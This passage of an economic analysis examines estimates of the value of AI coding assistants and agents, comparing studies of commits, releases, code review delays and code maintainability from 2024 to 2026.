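| 3.6%, in all programming | $23 billion | $38 billion |
| 6.0%, low estimate from experiments | $38 billion | $64 billion |
| 15.7%, high estimate from experiments | $100 billion | $167 billion |

The article gives a Python-only range of about $4 billion to $6 billion. For the experiments, it gives a range of $38 billion to $167 billion. The low end combines the lower productivity estimate with the lower labor cost, and the high end combines the higher estimate with the higher cost.

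The 3.6% is the increase in a developer's total commits when AI writes 29% of their functions, so it already accounts for the 29% AI share. Multiplying it by 29% again would wrongly reduce the gain to about 1% and the value to $7 billion to $11 billion. Readers of the press release could easily make this mistake, because the release introduces the dollar range with "If 29% of code is AI-assisted and productivity rises by 3.6%".

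The AI share affects the dollar value only through the size of the productivity gain. If the share rose to 40% and the relationship in the regression stayed the same, the gain would be about 5.0%, worth $32 billion to $53 billion a year.

The preprint's estimate of $9.6–14.4 billion is 2.4% of $400–600 billion in labor costs. Raising the productivity gain to 3.6% alone would have increased the estimate to $14.4–21.6 billion. The rest of the rise to $23–38 billion comes from the higher labor cost.

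The published range doesn't include uncertainty about the 3.6% estimate. If the article's estimate is about as precise as the preprint's, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2.8% to 4.4%. Combining this interval with the range of labor costs would give $18 billion to $47 billion, still assuming that AI caused the increase.

The $23–38 billion per year is the annual rate at the end of 2024. The same method would give a lower total for 2024 as a whole, because AI use was still rising during the year. The end-of-year rate is only about a tenth of one percent of US GDP.

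### The experiments behind the higher scenario

Daniotti and colleagues consider the time people take to finish a task arguably more relevant than the number of commits they make.

The largest effect comes from Peng and colleagues' web server trial. Its 95 freelance programmers took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 21% to 89%.

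*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on work closer to a professional programmer's job. In the trial, 96 Google engineers worked on a complex task of the kind they might do at the company, and a randomly chosen group could use three AI features. AI reduced the time the task took by about 21%, again with a wide confidence interval. Both trials predate the widespread use of coding agents, so they help estimate the value of AI in 2024 but not in 2026.

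The authors also cite Cui and colleagues' company trials, and they leave the details of how they averaged the studies to the supplement. Taking 29% of the Google result gives 6.1%, and taking 29% of the web server result gives 16.2%. These figures are close to the two ends of the authors' range, 6.0% and 15.7%, so the authors appear to have multiplied the experimental effects by the AI share.

This scaling works if AI did all the work in the experiments and now does 29% of the work. But programmers with Copilot still write some of the code themselves. If AI wrote half of the code for the web servers, scaling the 55.8% time saving from a 50% share to a 29% share would give a saving of 32%, twice the authors' upper estimate.

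Other problems could make the scaled gains too large. A simple web server is a standard program with many public examples, so AI may save more time on it than on typical work. AI also tends to write routine functions, so its 29% share may account for much less than 29% of programming time. The article doesn't cite METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers, although that trial used newer tools than the GitHub data cover.

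Saving a given percentage of time increases potential output by a larger percentage. If a task that used to take 100 minutes now takes 79, the developer has saved 21% of the time. In the original 100 minutes, they can now do 100/79 ≈ 1.27 tasks, which is 27% more output. A time saving of 55.8% corresponds to 126% more output.

The size of the difference at an AI share of 29% depends on what the 29% measures:

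| Time saved on a task with AI | Total time saved if 29% of tasks use AI | Extra output if 29% of tasks use AI | Extra output if 29% of hours use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| 55.8% | 16.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% |

These figures assume that all tasks would take equally long without AI. The AI share counts finished functions, so it is closer to a share of tasks than a share of hours. On that basis, the difference between saved time and extra output hardly matters for the Google result. For the web server result, 19.3% more output would raise the top of the range from $167 billion to about $205 billion. The authors describe 6.0% to 15.7% as an increase in productivity, but these numbers are closer to time savings.

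### Is an extra commit worth as much as an average one?

The baseline estimate assumes that a 3.6% increase in commits adds 3.6% to the value of the code produced. But developers usually do the most important work first. If AI gives a developer time for one more feature, that feature may have been a low priority and may be worth less than average.

Demirer and colleagues found some evidence that commits overstate the gain in finished software. With autonomous coding agents, commits rose by 180% but releases, the versions that developers make available to users, rose by only 30%. If the same ratio applied to the 3.6% increase in commits, releases would rise by 0.6%, worth $4 billion to $6 billion. This comparison is rough because the GitHub data mostly predate these agents and a commit can improve a program without leading to another release.

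Differences in pay could push the estimate in the other direction. Senior-level developers made most of the extra commits, and their time probably costs employers more. Suppose they account for 70% of the labor cost of coding and gain 6.2%, while early-career developers gain nothing. The average gain, weighted by cost, would then be 4.3%, worth $28 billion to $46 billion.

### Does open-source Python represent company code?

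The authors get the $23–38 billion estimate by applying the gain for developers of public Python projects to everyone whose job includes programming, in any language. For the lower scenario, they assume that AI has no effect outside Python and multiply the result by 17%.

The 17% comes from GitHut, a website that tracks the popularity of programming languages on GitHub, and the article links to its figures for pull requests. A language's share of pull requests may differ from its share of employers' spending, because companies maintain a lot of private code in other languages and many analysts write Python without opening pull requests.

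The assumption of no effect outside Python is also too pessimistic. Peng and colleagues found a large time saving in JavaScript, for example. The $4–6 billion range shows how much the total depends on other languages, but it isn't a likely estimate of that total.

The people included in the labor cost may differ from the GitHub developers in the study more than their programming languages do. The cost includes a small amount of programming by many people who are not professional programmers, such as online merchants. These people may have more in common with early-career developers, for whom the study found no significant gain, than with long-time GitHub contributors. However, gains were larger in the company trials, which suggests that employees may benefit more than volunteers.

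### What happens when code becomes cheaper?

The calculation also assumes that the price of code stays the same. If AI makes software cheaper to write, competition may force sellers to charge less. Buyers then gain, while programmers and software companies may earn less.

Suppose companies buy 1,000 software features a year for $1,000 each. Developers become 3.6% more productive, their hourly pay stays the same, and the price falls in line with the cost, to $965. The companies save $35 per feature, or $35,000 in total, almost the same as the $36,000 the study's method would give. If the lower price leads them to order another 50 features, they gain at most $35 on each of those, or $1,750 in total.

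With a productivity gain of 15.7%, the price would fall to $864, and buyers would save $136,000 on the original 1,000 features. If they ordered another 200, they could gain up to $27,000 more. The total gain would be between $136,000 and $163,000, compared with $157,000 at a fixed price. This fits the authors' conclusion that price effects mostly change the upper end of their range and hardly affect the lower end. The size of that change depends on how strongly demand for code responds to price, which is hard to measure. Their reference list includes studies of demand for patents and trademarks, probably as stand-ins for demand for code.

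Lower prices may have a larger effect on who benefits than on the total benefit. If buyers don't order more, developers need fewer hours to do the same work. The economy gains only if developers use the saved hours for something else of value.

The number of programming jobs may also change. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, find that US employment in programming-intensive occupations has grown much more slowly since the launch of ChatGPT, and that a slowdown in the industries employing coders doesn't explain this. Employers may need fewer additional coders because of AI, but the timing alone can't prove it. The dollar estimate is based on employment and pay as they were, so it can't show how much of the gain goes to workers.

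### Costs and benefits outside the calculation

The estimate is a gross value, because the authors don't subtract the cost of the AI tools. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts this cost at $100 to $250 per developer per month for moderate use and $500 to $2,000 for heavy use of agents. For a developer whose programming time costs $100,000 a year, a 3.6% gain is worth $3,600. Moderate use would cost $1,200 to $3,000 a year, leaving a net gain of $600 to $2,400. Heavy use would cost more than $3,600, though heavy users of agents presumably gain more than 3.6%. These are 2026 prices, and many developers in 2024 used free or cheap tools.

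A subscription costs the economy as a whole only the computing power, electricity and labor needed to provide the service, because the rest of what the employer pays is profit for the AI company.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* also counts the time developers spend using AI, such as 45 to 90 minutes writing instructions for a medium-sized feature and about four minutes checking each AI suggestion. Much of this time is already reflected in the 3.6%, because a developer who spends the afternoon checking AI code makes fewer commits that day. Subtracting it again would count it twice. The 3.6% doesn't include the time other people spend on the code, such as reviewing it or repairing it a year later. It also doesn't reflect changes in code quality, which the study did not measure.

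The estimate also excludes some benefits, such as time saved on work that never appears in a public repository and any gains outside the United States.

### Is the estimate conservative?

Daniotti and colleagues call their 3.6% baseline "conservative", which is reasonable compared with most of the experiments. Noise in the measured AI share also pulls the estimate toward zero, so the real gain could be larger.

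But the 3.6% could also be too high if new projects raise both AI use and commits. The study's correction for measurement error doesn't remove this problem.

To convert commits to dollars, the authors assume that the additional commits are as valuable as the rest and that the gain extends to all programming in the US. They also ignore the cost of the tools. All of these choices could make the estimate too high. The upper end also depends on a labor cost that probably includes too much work that is only marginally programming.

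The press release says that AI coding adds "at least $23 billion per year", a stronger claim than the article makes. The authors' own Python-only scenario is well below that figure. In the article, they conclude that the value is most likely "at least tens of billions", which is less precise but still treats the baseline as close to a minimum. About $23 billion a year is better understood as a plausible central estimate for late 2024, and the true value could be several times lower or higher. Neffke adds in the press release that the impact has probably grown since then. That is likely, because the tools have become much more capable and widely used, but it doesn't make the 2024 estimate conservative.

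## Do more commits mean more software?

As commits have increased, finished software has increased somewhat too, but by much less. In the most detailed study of the question, the percentage increase in commits was about five times the increase in releases. In a large study of companies, extra code did not measurably raise the number of tasks that teams completed. The *Science* study can't show either pattern because it doesn't measure output beyond commits.

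### What a commit count leaves out

Suppose the developer in the temperature project commits a chart that plots missing readings, recorded as −999, as real temperatures. That commit counts as much as a correct one. It also counts the same whether or not the owners wanted a chart, whether checking it takes five minutes or two hours, and whether or not someone has to rewrite it next year.

Commits made with an agent's help are also larger than those people make alone, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub. Ten commits in 2026 may therefore contain more code than ten in 2022, but agents tend to write more lines than a task needs.

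*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses the SPACE framework, which divides developers' productivity into satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency. A commit count measures activity, but it doesn't show whether the code reliably does its job, which is part of performance.

Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge this and leave code quality to future research. They suggest tracking how developers resolve reported problems, whether projects accept the code and how much of it automated tests cover, all of which would require new data. They also don't account for effects on co-workers, such as the time a colleague spends checking the extra commits.

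They still consider open-source Python informative, mainly because so much commercial software depends on open-source components. Open-source software is worth about $8.8 trillion to its users, according to an estimate cited in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024). That is a good reason to study this code, but the estimate is little help in judging the value of one more commit to an average project.

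### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and measured their output at six stages, from lines of code to releases. They had Microsoft's records of who used GitHub Copilot and when. For Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, they relied on traces in public projects, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads.

In a matched event study, the researchers paired each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many people who showed no sign of using AI in 2025 may have used it privately. They compared the percentage growth in each person's weekly output. For example, if an adopter went from 4 commits a week to 10 and the match went from 4 to 5, the estimated effect would be 150% minus 25%, or 125 percentage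 points.

The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, after the initial experimenting had passed. Interactive agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents complete a task alone and return the result.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
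| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | 30% |

Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, by a total of 140% when interactive agents are added, and by a total of 180% when autonomous agents are added too. With all three, the number of projects rises by only about 50% and the number of releases by about 30%.

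These totals are sums of separate estimates. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025. Nobody followed one group through all three kinds of tool.

The 30% figure for releases also excludes autonomous agents, because Demirer and colleagues couldn't isolate their effect on releases. It is fairer to compare that figure with the 145% rise in commits from autocomplete and interactive agents, which is still much larger.

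The release estimates are also less certain than the commit estimates. They cover only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which was about one in six Claude Code adopters. Releases rose by 29% after people adopted Claude Code, but the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and for Codex were close to zero. Some finished software never appears as a release on GitHub. For example, a team can update a website without publishing a numbered version.

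The headline commit figures average each person's percentage change, so they don't measure growth in total commits. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier commits gives a rise of roughly 70% in the total, compared with the headline 109%. For autocomplete, the same calculation gives about 23%, compared with 36%.

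### Why the gains might shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. Someone has to turn lines into a working file, check the pull request and decide when a version is ready. If AI increases the amount of code but not the amount of this human work, only part of the gain carries through each stage.

With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, the rule for each step is:

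gain at next stage = (0.75 × gain at this stage⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

A gain here is a multiple, so 1.10 means 10% more. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work at the next stage. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the rule five times gives:

| Stage | Predicted | Estimated from data |
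|---|---|---|
| Files | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| Commits | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Pull requests | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Projects | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Releases | 1.09 | 1.10 |

Even with unlimited code from autocomplete, the model predicts only about 9% more releases, almost the same as with 3.28 times as much code. In this model, further gains have to come from help at later stages. Interactive agents seem to provide some of that help. They raised the number of files changed by 187%, whereas in the model extra lines alone could raise it by at most 59%.

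The model fits well, but it has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to only five results, and the authors call it highly stylized. If AI makes it easy to start small experiments that nobody intends to release, commits would also rise faster than releases, even when no reviewer is overworked.

### Do people use the extra software?

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google's Play Store had been falling but recovered modestly, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

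Total use of new apps did not rise as more apps were released. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals were flat or falling in all three stores with usage data. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, but they conclude that the new apps did not benefit consumers by matching their needs better. I think this conclusion goes too far. Someone who builds an app to track one family's allergies may get a lot of value from it even if it never gets ten ratings. The study's data also exclude software that companies write for internal use.

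### What happened inside companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on work that GitHub's public records miss. The August 2026 version covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, and included code, task lists, calendars and AI use.

Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that hadn't yet. This comparison works if the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delayed some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, although a firm that approves new tools quickly may also be improving in other ways.

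| After the firm adopts | Lines of code added | Commits | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| AI agents | 30% | 20% | 23% |

All three increases for agents were statistically significant. For assistants, only the rise in commits was.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work using Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks. A task normally counts as resolved once its code is in use, and a group of tasks called an epic represents a whole feature or project. Both measures rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither increase was statistically significant. The estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%, but not a smaller gain, and even 10% would matter a lot to a company.

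Output could appear flat if teams took on bigger tasks, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change. They also found no clear evidence that firms used the time saved to cut staff. The estimates for agents rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%, but for engineers alone they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

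Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Suppose a team writes 20 pull requests a week and can review at most 22. If agents increase the number of pull requests by 23%, to almost 25, the team finishes only 22, a gain of 10%, and its backlog grows by two or three a week. If each review also takes longer, the 10% gain can disappear.

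Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November 2026. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the new version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data through August 2026. The percentages above come from the earlier, August version.

### Coordination in open-source projects

Song and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem with much older tools. They used GitHub's internal records to compare open-source projects whose developers used Copilot in 2021 and 2022 with projects where nobody did. Copilot use was associated with 5.9% more code contributions per project, but also with an 8% increase in coordination time, the time needed to get a contribution into the project.

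More than half of the 5.9% increase in contributions came from more people taking part. The number of people contributing code rose by 3.4%, and contributions per person rose by 2.1%. More people also joined the discussions about each change, which helps to explain the delay. On balance, projects still accepted more contributions in good time.

The delays grew most for peripheral developers, who contribute occasionally and know the project less well. Core developers, who run the project, increased their contributions more. This difference resembles the experience gap in the *Science* study, but it may come from familiarity with the project rather than years of programming.

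Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after they adopted agents and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same thing happened in projects without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Awan also found somewhat more testing after adoption, and pull request descriptions grew 77% longer. Longer descriptions may help reviewers, but an AI can also pad them without any effort from the developer.

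### Is AI-assisted code harder to maintain?

If AI-assisted code were harder to change, extra commits today would create extra work later. Borg and colleagues tested whether it is harder to change in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each new participant one of the resulting programs to extend without AI.

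People with AI finished the first phase with a median time saving of 30.7%. The newcomers who then worked on AI-assisted code were slightly faster than those who worked on the other code, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI-assisted code also had a slightly higher quality score, but that difference was significant only when the developer who first wrote the code was a habitual AI user. The score comes from CodeScene, a company that employs Borg, but the time measurements don't depend on the score.

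The experiment by Borg and colleagues is fairly good evidence that AI assistance doesn't make code immediately harder for someone else to change. It covers one application and one round of changes, so it can't show what happens when a project adds AI-written code for years. Borg and colleagues recommend studying bloated programs and developers who no longer understand their own code. They ran the experiment in late 2024, when participants mostly used autocomplete and chat.

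He, Miller and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. The title of their study, which Demirer and colleagues cite, describes faster work in the short term and more complex code in the long term. The two results can both be true, because code can be easy to extend once and still build up into a program that is hard to manage.

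### Why are these effects so much larger than 3.6%?

The 109% rise in commits from interactive agents is about 30 times the 3.6% rise in the *Science* study. The difference is partly due to better tools, but estimates for the older tools also vary widely.

| Study | What changed | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | A project used Copilot, 2021–2022 | 2.1% more contributions per developer |
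| Daniotti and colleagues | A developer's AI share rose from 0 to 29%, 2019–2024 | 3.6% more commits |
| Chen and Stratton | A firm adopted AI assistants | 9% more commits |
| Cui and colleagues | A developer used Copilot in a company trial | 13.6% more commits |
| Demirer and colleagues | A developer started using autocomplete, 2022 | 36% more commits |
| Chen and Stratton | A firm adopted AI agents | 20% more commits |
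| Demirer and colleagues | A developer started using interactive agents, 2025 | 109% more commits |

Two of these studies measured older and newer tools with the same method. Agents had about twice the effect of assistants in Chen and Stratton's data, and interactive agents had three times the effect of autocomplete in Demirer and colleagues' data. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the gain also rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Autocomplete users in 2022 had the same model throughout and showed no such rise. Newer tools therefore probably account for a two- to threefold difference, but the 36% for autocomplete, an older tool, is still ten times the 3.6%.

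Someone who starts using an agent may go well beyond a 29% AI share. But the *Science* model predicts only about 13% more commits even if AI writes every function, so a larger share can't explain the gap by itself. Chen and Stratton's estimates are lower than those of Demirer and colleagues partly because Chen and Stratton count a firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers ignore the tool.

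The studies differ in the developers and periods of work they cover. The autocomplete gain was 85% among the least active quarter of developers but only 21% among the more active half. Demirer and colleagues include weeks without commits, while the *Science* regression leaves out quarters without any. If AI keeps people working on a project they would otherwise have dropped, their event study counts much more of that gain than the regression does.

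To check whether people adopt tools when they are about to be busy, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a program for packaging software that doesn't use AI. Docker adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. That is about a fifth of the 109% increase for interactive agents but almost two-thirds of the 36% increase for autocomplete. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so 23% is an upper limit on the bias from timing. Even so, the autocomplete estimate is more doubtful than the agent estimate.

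Measurement error in the recorded AI share shrinks the *Science* estimate. Suppose starting autocomplete raised a developer's AI share from 0 to 29% and truly increased commits by 36%. For error alone to reduce the estimate to 3.6%, its variance would have to be about eight times the variance of real changes in AI use. If the error had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, real changes would have to have one of only about 7 points. Error could explain the whole difference, but that would be surprising.

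The evidence can roughly separate the effect of newer tools from the rest of the gap, but not how much of the rest comes from noise, the choice of developers or busy periods. Researchers could learn more by running the *Science* classifier on Python code by developers whose Copilot records are available, then estimating the gain for the same people from the classifier and from the records. If the classifier still gave a much smaller figure, the choice of developers could not be the reason.

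### Coding tools since 2024

In February 2025, two months after the *Science* data end, GitHub added an interactive agent to Copilot, and in May it launched an autonomous one. By early 2026, Claude Code alone accounted for more than 5% of public commits on GitHub. The true share was probably higher, because developers often commit its work under their own names. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 225.8 million public commits and pull requests to coding agents as of 1 December 2026.

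*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) finds that the adoption rate for coding agents in projects created after August 2025 was more than twice that in the earlier *Agentic Much?* sample. AI also contributed to a larger share of the newer projects' commits.

The 2024 formula isn't a reliable guide to the effect of coding agents, because it comes from a period when developers used AI for suggestions and chat. It would predict about 10% more commits at an AI share of 80%. With agents, the same share may go with a very different change in output, and developers may also check each commit more or less than before.

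Even the newer studies are somewhat out of date. In the event study by Demirer and colleagues, the most recent adopters started in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between commits and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the reviewing and other late-stage work.
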